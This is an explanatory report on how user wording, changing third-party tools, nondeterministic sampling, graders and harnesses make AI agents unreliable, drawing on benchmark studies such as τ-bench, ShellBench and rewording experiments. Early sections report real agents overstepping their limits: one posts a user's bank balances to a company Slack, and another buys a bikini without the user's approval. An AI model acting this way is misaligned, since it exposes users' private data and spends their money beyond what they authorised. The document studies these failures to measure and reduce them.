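# How user wording and changing tools make AI agents unreliable, and how to measure it

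## What differs between a test and real use?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, over one or more steps. The tools are software functions that do things like search a calendar, send a message or pay a bill. Developers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. A good score means the agent can do those tasks as the testers worded them, with the tools the testers supplied. After release, users write the requests, and other companies often maintain the tools.

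Shane Mac, a chief executive in Nashville, had used a personal agent since August without trouble when an employee alerted him to a message on the company's Slack. The message showed Mac's bank balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring bills, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in October 2026. Mac ran two agents on Grok Bot, a product of SpaceXAI. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" had access to his work Slack. Personal CFO still posted his finances to the company after confusing chat groups with similar names. Mac thought the agent had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. He said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

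Other users in the same article describe comparable failures. Annica Benning's shopping agent normally sent her a link to approve a purchase, but it bought a bikini without her approval. She thinks this happened because the agent used store credit, which did not trigger the link. Shalini Dinesh let Meta's Muse organise her son's birthday party, and it merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. She also found that it needed a plain yes or no from parents and could not use a reply like "Oh great, see you there." These are the users' own accounts, and they cannot show how common such errors are. Still, agents that handled the usual case failed on an unusual detail, such as a second chat group with a similar name or a purchase made without a credit card.

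### One request from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment for an airline's customer service agent that can search flights, change or cancel bookings and issue refunds. The environment has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, a written airline policy, and 13 tools, 6 of which can alter the database.

Suppose a customer writes, "Please move my flight on booking K7Q2XM from Friday to Saturday, evening if possible." The developer has already supplied instructions, which include the airline's policy on fares, baggage and refunds, and a toolset. The toolset is all the tools the agent can call in a given run, with their names, descriptions and parameters. The model receives the instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's message together as text.

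The model cannot open the database itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it might call `get_reservation` with the booking number. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks this step into separate decisions: whether to call a tool, which tool to call, which parameters it needs and what values to give them. The model can get any one of these wrong and the others right.

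The harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools (some papers call it a scaffold), then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model uses that result to choose its next step. Here, the booking is a basic economy ticket, which the policy does not allow the agent to change. The agent explains this, searches for Saturday evening flights and offers to cancel the old booking and make a new one. If the customer agrees, the agent makes the calls to cancel, refund and rebook. The whole attempt, from first message to last, is one run.

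Success depends on the end state, which is the condition of the database, files or accounts after the agent has finished. In the flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may announce that it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. The tools catch some errors along the way. In the environment of Yao and colleagues, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error message. But the baggage allowance appears only in the policy text. The agent has to work out from membership status and cabin class how many bags the customer must pay for, and the booking tool does not correct a wrong number.

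### What a benchmark holds fixed

Yao and colleagues score a run by comparing the final database with a goal state they wrote beforehand. They also check that the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed. A run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

This method works only if each task has exactly one correct end state. A language model plays the customer, using a hidden instruction that gives the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. If the instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer might name a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the final databases would differ even if the agent made no mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each instruction, read the transcript and removed any ambiguity, repeating this until they saw only one possible outcome. The customer's wording still varies somewhat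 because the model writes new messages in each run, but all the versions come from one script, and the tools and their descriptions stay the same.

Anthropic advises that two experts, judging independently, should agree on whether a run passed, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. An evaluator who ignores this advice will blame the agent for failures caused by the test. But cleaning up a test also removes much of what customers do, and the resulting success rate (the share of runs that complete the task) applies to one script and one toolset.

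Other benchmarks are at least as fixed. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that programming benchmarks generally give each task a single description. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared six earlier tool-use benchmarks and found none whose tools changed over time. Evaluators have begun to vary the simulated users. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, reports results on the original τ-bench, which has 13 airline tools, and on τ-trait, an extension that gives the simulated users varied personas.

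### Six sources of variation and who controls them

Mohammadi and colleagues separate consistency, which is stability when the same task is repeated, from robustness, which is stability when the input or environment changes. Repeated runs test consistency. The other five rows of the table concern robustness, and different people are responsible for them.

| Source of variation | In the airline example | Who controls it | Why the developer cannot fix it in advance |
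|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The same message leads to a correct rebooking once and a wrong refusal the next time | Model provider | Chance plays a part in the model's output, and each customer gets one draw |
| The user's wording | "Please change my Friday flight to Saturday" or "fri flight to sat pls" | User | New customers phrase things in ways that nobody has collected |
| Missing information | The customer has two bookings and does not say which | User | Only the customer knows the answer, and may not realise that the agent needs it |
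| Choice and description of tools | The airline and a hotel partner both offer a tool named `search` | Developer chooses the tools; tool provider often writes the descriptions | The developer may have no say over a provider's text |
| Changed interfaces | The parameter `date` becomes `departure_date` | Tool provider | The change comes after deployment, sometimes without notice |
| Temporary faults | The flight search times out | Tool provider | Nobody knows beforehand which run the fault will hit |

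The division is less clear for personal agents, whose users choose some of the tools. Mac linked one agent to his bank and another to his work Slack, and SpaceXAI could not have tested every combination of accounts and chat groups.

All six sources can cause failures even when no one intends harm. Prompt injection, by contrast, is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool's description. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) calls the variant that uses a tool's description tool poisoning.

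### How differently people ask for the same thing

Logs of real use are the best evidence of how far requests differ from test material. Kim and colleagues started from a public dataset of more than 6,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. They kept the first request of each session and dropped any that was not an actionable task in the user's own words, which left 718 requests. They then used a language model to classify these requests, along with 1,229 problem descriptions from two widely used programming benchmarks, by the information they contained and their writing style.

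The real requests were very different from the benchmark descriptions. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated little or nothing beyond the problem, leaving out the steps to reproduce it and what the program should do instead. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were as bare. Most of the real requests (87%) were casual, while most of the benchmark descriptions (94%) were formal. A developer who tuned a coding agent on the benchmark descriptions would therefore be preparing it for messages that its users seldom send. These users were programmers, and others, such as airline customers, may well write differently.

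Each programmer in these logs had a different problem, so the logs cannot show how many ways people express the same need. To measure that, researchers have to give many people the same situation. For the UQV100 dataset, crowd workers read a short backstory, such as one about someone who has heard of a cheap computer and wonders what it costs, and then wrote the web search they would make. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, report an average of 57.7 different queries per backstory, even after spelling correction. They labelled the differences in a sample of 550 pairs of queries. About 57% of the differences kept the meaning the same, by reordering words, swapping in synonyms or turning a question into keywords. The other 43% changed what the person was asking for. For example, one worker asked which spiders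 can bite a gardener, while another with the same backstory asked for the signs of a spider bite.

That last figure matters for testing agents. A rewording, in the strict sense, asks for the same outcome in different words, and an agent should treat it as the same task. But people with the same need often ask for something slightly different, in which case a different result may be correct. The three annotators also agreed only moderately on the labels.

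A commercial experiment with chatbots provides similar evidence. SparkToro, a marketing research firm, asked 142 people to write their own prompt about headphones for a family member who travels. Almost no two prompts looked alike, and their similarity in meaning averaged only 0.081, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. SparkToro's partner, Gumshoe.ai, sells tools for tracking AI recommendations, and the study was not peer reviewed. The study also tested product recommendations, which require only an answer, so the chatbots could not leave errors in a database. The answers varied less than the prompts, with Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appearing in 55% to 77% of the 994 responses. Varied wording does not necessarily produce varied results, so its effect on agents needs to be measured separately.

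Evidence suggests that even a large set of real requests collected before launch would become outdated. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English prompts from WildChat, a log of a million queries to OpenAI models. They used MAUVE, a measure of how far two bodies of text overlap, on which values near 0 mean a large difference. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places only 0.05. MAUVE picks up changes in subject as well as phrasing, so these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from wording. An individual's wording can also change. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) follows one user who, over seven sessions, dropped "please" and ended up stringing bare instructions together.

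### Tools that somebody else maintains

An airline might write all its own tools, but many developers connect tools from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the agent's software connects to it through a client. The client requests a list of tools, receives each one's name, description and parameters, and can then call any of them. *DADL* (2026), a proposal for describing tool libraries, points out that the protocol standardises this exchange but leaves the content of the list to the server. The model may therefore choose a tool based on text written by someone the developer doesn't know.

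Anyone can publish a server in the public MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers when Kraishan counted in August 2026. Among the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed the description, software packages or network addresses they advertised. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while, for example, the description or the address behind them changed. Some of these edits will have been harmless. A larger gap is that the registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so a developer could not use it to find out that a parameter had been renamed.

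Liu and colleagues studied the tools in 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5% had been modified and 22.1% removed by the latest version. Some of the modified tools will also have started doing something new, so not all of these changes are interface drift, which is a change in a tool's names, parameters or output format while its function stays the same. A developer can keep using an old version of a package that runs on the company's own machines, but can't do the same with a server that the provider runs.

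Clients may not receive a warning when a server's tools change. The draft Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers notify clients of changes to their tool list, but this applies only to servers that have declared the feature and clients that have subscribed to it. The standard itself also changes. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a version in July that removed the opening handshake between client and server, and published migration notes for the changes that break existing software.

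Temporary faults are even harder to test for, because a server can pass every check before launch and fail later. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) explains that a server may compile and start normally but violate the protocol once it is running. Liu and colleagues tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute the drop mainly to compatibility conflicts that arose as the servers evolved, so much of it probably reflects lasting decay rather than temporary outages. An airline's own booking system should be much more reliable than a collection of community projects, but the timing of a single fault can still determine the end state. If the booking tool fails just after the agent has cancelled the Friday flight, and the agent does not recover, the customer is left without a flight.

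## How much does an agent vary when nothing changes?

Suppose an evaluator rewrites the airline customer's message as "fri flight to sat pls", and an agent that handled the original correctly now fails. The new wording may have caused the failure, or the agent might have failed on a second attempt at the original message too. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs to know how often the agent's results differ when the request, the tools and the harness stay the same.

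### Why identical inputs give different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives `get_reservation` a 70% chance and `search_flights` 30%, about three runs in ten will start by searching for flights. The temperature setting controls how strongly this sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input always produces the same text.

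In practice, the same input often doesn't produce the same output, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of an addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, since the same sum in the same order gives the same answer every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the other cause, which He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab identified in 2025. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip splits up a sum. The same message can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on how many other requests the server is handling. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens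 are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can swap them, and all the text that follows may then diverge. The type and number of chips and the precision of the arithmetic also matter, according to the evidence that *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reviews.

Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the server. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that the result no longer depended on the batch, and a small open model then produced identical output in 1,000 runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version by another team cut the loss to about 34%. An airline that rents its model from a provider can't control whose requests share its batch. Repeatable output can also be wrong. If a near-tie always resolves to the wrong option, every customer who sends that exact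 message gets the same bad rebooking, and adding a comma changes the scores again.

### How one difference changes the later steps

Each new token depends on everything the model has written so far and on the results of its tool calls, so a different first step changes the input to the second. In one run, the airline agent looks up the booking first, so its input includes the basic economy fare from the start. In another, it searches Saturday's flights first and offers the customer a 7 p.m. departure before checking the fare type. It should then withdraw the offer, but it may go ahead and break the policy instead.

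Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. They ran each of three models in two harnesses, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in total. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences led to different ways of solving the problem.

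Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any case. The overall success rate still had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points between repetitions. In one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview also solved only 20.4% of the tasks at temperature zero, compared with 31.4% at the normal temperature. Across all the settings, the best and worst of ten repetitions were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A developer who runs a benchmark once before a change and once after it could easily mistake a gap of two or three points for progress.

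### Success once, at least once and every time

An agent's average score over 500 tasks changes only a little between runs because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. The outcome for an individual customer can still vary, so evaluators also run the same task several times and score the runs together. Pass@k, popularized by Chen and colleagues' 2021 evaluation of code-writing models, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench in 2024, is the probability that all k runs succeed. It is the better measure for an airline, which can't let its agent rebook a customer three times and pick the best result.

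An evaluator estimates both from a larger number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs at a task, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Take an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs at one task. Its pass@1 is 80%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so its pass^3 is 46.7%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because with only two failures any three runs must include a success. Simply cubing the 80% would give 51.2% for pass^3, which is too generous on average, because cubing an uncertain success rate inflates it.

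An agent's results can vary widely between identical runs. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt in the harness its developers trained it in. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

### Three attempts at everyday tasks

Those models were fairly small or specialised. More recent figures for leading models come from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in November on 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant or answering a clinic. The tasks were based on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. Each came with a workspace of typically about 188 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, and gave each combination three attempts at every task. They left out one pairing of model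 and harness, which made 53,100 runs in total.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. These figures are enough to calculate the share of tasks it passed exactly once and exactly twice, and to compare its results with those of a hypothetical agent that has a 62.5% chance of passing on every task.

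| Result of three attempts at a task | GPT-6 Astra | Same 62.5% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two pass | about 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One passes | about 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None passes | 24.9% | 5.3% |

The imaginary agent would pass about 95% of tasks at least once, but only 24% every time. Astra's failures are much more concentrated. About two-thirds of its failed attempts came from tasks it failed all three times, compared with 14% for the imaginary agent. Much of Astra's unreliability is therefore predictable, in that it fails the same tasks repeatedly. (A "task" here means a task in one harness at one effort level, so some of the concentration may come from harnesses that suit Astra badly.) Three failures don't prove that Astra can't do a task, since an agent with a 30% chance of passing would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

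The remaining 26.3% of tasks had mixed results, and this variation is the baseline for any test of wording or tools. In a mixed set of three attempts, two of the three possible pairs contain one pass and one failure, so an evaluator who ran Astra twice on each task would get one of each on about 17.5% of tasks. If the evaluator reworded the request between the two runs, and the rewording had no effect, almost 9% of tasks would still go from success to failure, and as many would go from failure to success.

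Models with similar average pass rates can also differ in consistency. In a harness called Pi, Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 54.6%. But Gemini passed all three attempts on 41.7% of tasks, while Muse did so on 35.7%.

### Variation that comes from the grader

Some of this disagreement comes from the grading. For 90 of the 100 tasks, Koc and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models tested, to judge each run against a list of criteria. A run had to meet every criterion to pass. On one task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant for a dinner, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not properly name the files behind the choice, which the request had asked them to do. A user who mainly wanted a restaurant might have been happy with most of those 331 answers.

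Human annotators agreed with the judge on 89.9% of 278 criteria. They agreed less often when the judge marked a failure, confirming 64 of 80. Koc and colleagues also had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a failure. An agent could therefore do the same work three times and still get mixed results, so the 48.8% probably understates how consistent Astra is. The check was small and does not show by how much.

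A fixed grading script avoids this problem, but the gap remains. MacAgentBench tests agents on 676 tasks in Mac applications and grades them with a script that checks the final state of the machine. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that the best setup solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% in all four.

### Variation that comes from the harness

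A baseline also applies to only one harness. In ShellBench, the harness explained 16.5% of the variation in scores among the five strongest models, while the model explained 65.6%. Across all models, the average success rate ranged only from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, and the harness explained 0.36% of the variation, while the model explained 95.7%. The harness's share was so small because the models' success rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, which makes almost any other effect look small.

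For a developer who has already chosen a model, changing the harness can make a bigger difference than most benchmark improvements. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Changing the harness could also reverse a ranking. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code. By comparison, when Koc and colleagues repeated an unchanged configuration, its overall score typically had a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

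These comparisons can't explain why a harness helps or hurts, because each one simultaneously changes the instructions, the tools and the software that runs them. The harness ranking is also unstable. OpenClaw, which several of the authors maintain, came first by a hundredth of a point. When the authors rescored the runs without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding stale information, Codex rose from fourth to first and OpenClaw dropped to fourth.

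### Do agents that act consistently succeed more often?

Checking the end state requires knowing the right answer. If unreliable agents also behaved erratically, a developer could spot them without it by comparing their tool calls across runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested this with six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times, which gave 1,140 records of tool calls. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

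Yagubyan's main measure compares the order in which two runs call their tools. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divides this by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if one run calls `get_contact` and `send_email`, and another calls `search_contacts` before the same two, they differ by one insertion and the longer run has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average over all pairs of runs was 0.87. The arguments the models gave to those tools were less consistent, at 0.69 on a separate scale of overlap. The final messages to the user were word-for-word the same less than 5% of the time.

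Yagubyan then split the model-task combinations into two groups by how similar their tool sequences were. The more consistent group was correct 90.2% of the time and the less consistent group 61.2%. Differences in arguments did not predict success, and Yagubyan calls them benign. Many were, such as a different search phrase that found the same email. But arguments can still matter, because an airline agent can call the right booking tool with the wrong date and book the customer on the wrong day.

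The gap between 90.2% and 61.2% is also partly due to the grading. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so skipping one in some runs lowered both an agent's consistency and its score. The comparison also mixes easy and hard tasks, and a hard task could make an agent both erratic and wrong. Across individual combinations, the correlation was a modest 0.32. The models were older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, all run at temperature 1. An agent that makes the same mistake every time scores perfectly on consistency, which is a serious limitation because many of Astra's failures on ShellBench recurred.

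### Does leaving the usual path cause failure?

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) controls for task difficulty by comparing each model's attempts at the same task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models made three attempts at each of 108 long tasks involving software such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets. All three attempts failed in 65.0% of model-task pairs and succeeded in 12.5%. Lee studied the remaining 22.5%, where the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task.

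For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's adherence to this usual path is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number that appear in the run, the list or both. A run that used exactly the listed tools would score 1. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.077. The gap remained after several checks, including one for run length.

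In one of Lee's examples, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone, a kind of project deadline, on GitHub. In one run it finished in six steps. In another it made the same choices for five steps, then departed from the usual path by fetching a web page in the wrong format. It made 32 more calls outside that path and never wrote the file it needed.

Lee concludes that departures from the usual path cause failure, reasoning that chance alone decides which tools a model uses in a given run, much as a coin toss decides who gets the drug in a medical trial. But chance also affects everything else in the run, so a single mistake can cause both the departure and the failure. Suppose the airline agent misreads Saturday the 14th as the 15th, finds no evening flights and tries a series of other tools before giving up. Holding it to the usual tools would not have corrected the date. Comparing runs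 of the same model on the same task rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but not mistakes that occur in only some runs.

The timing of the gap doesn't show whether unusual tool calls cause failure either. Successful and failed runs had similar adherence for the first half, and differed clearly only near the end. The choice of first tool made no difference, since runs that opened with a less common one succeeded 51.3% of the time. The late gap is compatible with the early divergence that Bjarnason and colleagues found, because they counted any difference in the text, and most such differences are harmless. Lee takes the late gap as a sign of gradual drift, in which each unusual call makes another more likely. But the same pattern would appear if runs went wrong for some other reason and the agent then tried unusual tools to recover. The measure also favours a late gap, because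 the usual path can include the final steps. In the GitHub example, two of the path's three tools wrote the file and declared the task done, so a run that got stuck earlier would miss both, whatever the cause.

Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could explain both the departures and the failures, so the data support a link between the two but not the claim that departures cause failures. Lee also proposes a monitor that would check runs when they are three-quarters complete and restart the third that have strayed furthest. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, but no one has tried it. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful ones do, whereas ordinary attempts in these mixed pairings succeeded only about 49% of the time. In real use, restarting also wouldn't undo earlier actions,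 such as cancelling a booking. To test the causal claim directly, Lee suggests copying a run at the three-quarter mark, letting one copy continue, steering the other back to the usual tools, and comparing how often each succeeds.

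## How much does the wording of a request matter?

An agent can complete a request once and fail when given the same message again, so a single failure after a rewording is weak evidence that the wording caused it. To show that wording matters, an evaluator has to compare success rates on original and reworded requests across many tasks and find a larger gap than repeated runs of the same requests would produce.

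### From written answers to tool calls

Any change to the text that a language model receives can alter what it writes. A robust model would still give equivalent answers to equivalent prompts. Researchers first measured the effect of such changes on models that only wrote answers. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) summarises the studies of 2023 and 2024. Some tests changed a prompt's format, through typos, punctuation, spacing or accents on letters, and others paraphrased the instruction. Ackerman and colleagues (2024), for example, paraphrased users' queries to test models on question answering and classification.

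When researchers turned to tool use, they began with the tools. In 2024, Ye and colleagues altered the names and descriptions of functions, in the extreme case until they revealed nothing about what the function did. Lu and colleagues added distracting tools. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor thought the user's wording deserved more attention, because developers usually control how they describe their tools but can't control what people type. (Developers who connect third-party tools have less of that control.)

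The wording of a request can cause more kinds of errors when an agent uses tools. A chatbot can phrase a correct answer differently and still be correct, but an agent that changes the date in a tool call may book the wrong flight. Suppose the airline customer writes, "Could I fly Saturday instead of Friday?" The agent may explain the airline's general policy without calling a tool to look up the booking. It may choose the wrong tool and book a Saturday flight without dealing with the Friday one. It may call the right tool with the wrong date. Or it may find a Saturday flight but stop before booking it.

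### One verb and the decision to call a tool

Qwen3-8B, an open model, begins every tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its reply shows whether it is calling a tool or answering directly. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used this marker in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* to find out what drives that choice.

Gong and colleagues took programming exercises from four public test sets and wrote each request in two versions that differed by a single verb, keeping the available tool and the surrounding instructions the same. One version used a verb that asks for action, such as "write" or "build", and the other used one that asks for analysis, such as "discuss" or "explore". They kept only the pairs in which the model called the tool when given the action verb and replied with text when given the analysis verb. They built 500 such pairs for each of seven models from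 the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, but did most of the detailed work on Qwen3-8B, set to reply without first writing out its reasoning.

Because of this selection, the verb decides the outcome in every pair, so the pairs can't show how often changing one verb would flip the decision in ordinary use. "Write" and "discuss" also have slightly different meanings. Someone who asks an agent to discuss a sorting function probably wants an explanation, so a reply in text is the right response. The experiment shows that one word can settle the decision in a prompt of several hundred tokens. Because the two requests differ in meaning, it doesn't test rewordings in the strict sense or show that these models are unreliable.

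Gong and colleagues then looked for the decision inside the model. Qwen3-8B processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. For 300 pairs of requests, they averaged the difference between the two versions' numbers at one layer, at the last position before the reply. When they added this average difference to the model's numbers during the "discuss" requests in the other 200 pairs, the model called the tool every time, and when they subtracted it during the "write" requests, the model never called it.

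Removing parts of the text that a harness supplies also changed how often the model called a tool. The model almost never called one without the template that shows how to format a tool call, but with the template alone it nearly always did, even for requests with analysis verbs. With the full instructions, the probability of a tool call was about 85% for a neutral request and 0.4% for one with an analysis verb. So the instructions create a tendency to call tools, and verbs like "discuss" suppress it. The tool's description made the model much more sensitive to the request's wording, although filler text of the same length produced part of this effect. The same change of wording could therefore matter a lot in one harness and very little in another.

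The same internal difference had a weaker effect in realistic conversations. Gong and colleagues used customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the model had 16 to 43 tools and a long message history. Subtracting the difference prevented 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it caused a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. Nobody altered the customer's words, so these results concern the model's internal decision. The study also measured only the first token of each reply, so it is unclear whether a wrong decision would have ruined the task or the agent would have recovered a step later.

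Rewording a request without changing its meaning might still affect whether an agent acts on it or only provides information. A customer who writes "Could you look into moving my flight to Saturday?" may be politely asking for the change, but someone who only wants information could use the same words. Measuring this risk requires rewordings that keep the requested outcome the same.

### Rewording requests for a single tool call

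Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor of IBM Research tested such rewordings on 200 requests from the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model turns a request into the right tool call. They had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, rephrase each request without changing the values the call needs. One request asked what a $200,000 property would be worth after five years of depreciation. The new version called the property an asset and replaced "annual depreciation rate of 3%" with "loses 3 percent of its worth each year". One of the researchers checked 50 rewordings and found no change of meaning, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of the full set could still contain errors.

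All nine models did worse on the reworded requests.

| Model | Original requests correct | Reworded requests correct | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 16.0 |
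| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 17.5 |

Rewording the requests lowered scores by 8% to 19% relative to the original scores. The paper lists an 11% loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the paper's own scores give 17%. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the rewordings but gained no obvious advantage from this.

Much of this drop comes from the grading. The benchmark can check a tool call by comparing it with a list of acceptable values for each argument or by running it in a simulated environment. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor used only the first check, and the lists were written with the original wording in mind. One request was for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the list included "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The reworded request used "Miami,FL", so the models passed "Miami, FL" to the weather tool, and the benchmark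 marked them wrong.

Mismatched argument values accounted for 70% to 90% of the errors, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that most of the failures come from the evaluation method rather than the models. If the same share applies to the extra errors that rewording caused, and all of those mismatches are harmless, Llama 3.1 70B's drop of 14 points would shrink to between 1.4 and 4.2 points. The true effect could be larger, because a mismatch can also be a real mistake, and they don't count the harmless and harmful ones separately. Whether a mismatch is harmless also depends on the tool. A weather service that parses place names would treat "Miami, FL" and "Miami, Florida" alike, while one that looks up exact strings might return an error.

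The experiment therefore suggests that rewording a request for a single tool call lowers scores by somewhere between very little and about 14 points on average. All nine models are also old by now, since they came from the January 2025 leaderboard.

### Rewording whole tasks

Running the whole task and checking its result avoids some of this ambiguity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study presented at ICML, tested 15 models this way. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The study covers several aspects of reliability, including sensitivity to wording.

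The researchers used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps before giving a short answer, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists the faults that other researchers had found in the remaining 24. Some answer keys, for example, required an agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks however they were worded.

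Each model attempted every task five times in its original wording. GPT-4o then wrote five rewordings of each task, and every model received the same ones. Rabanser and colleagues defined four levels of change, from swapping synonyms to rewriting the whole request in a conversational style. Their main results use the level they call naturalistic, which imitates hurried typing with typos, abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, they also told the simulated user to write its later messages in a matching style.

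Prompt robustness is the success rate on reworded requests divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages it across the two benchmarks and reports scores from 0.76 to 0.96 for 15 models, with a mean of 0.86. An agent that completes 80% of tasks in their original wording would complete about 61% of the reworded ones with the lowest score, 69% with the mean score and 77% with the highest.

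The same models coped much better when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats than when they reworded requests. Twelve of the 15 scored at least 0.95 with tool failures and nine with format changes, but only two with reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but stumble over informal phrasing.

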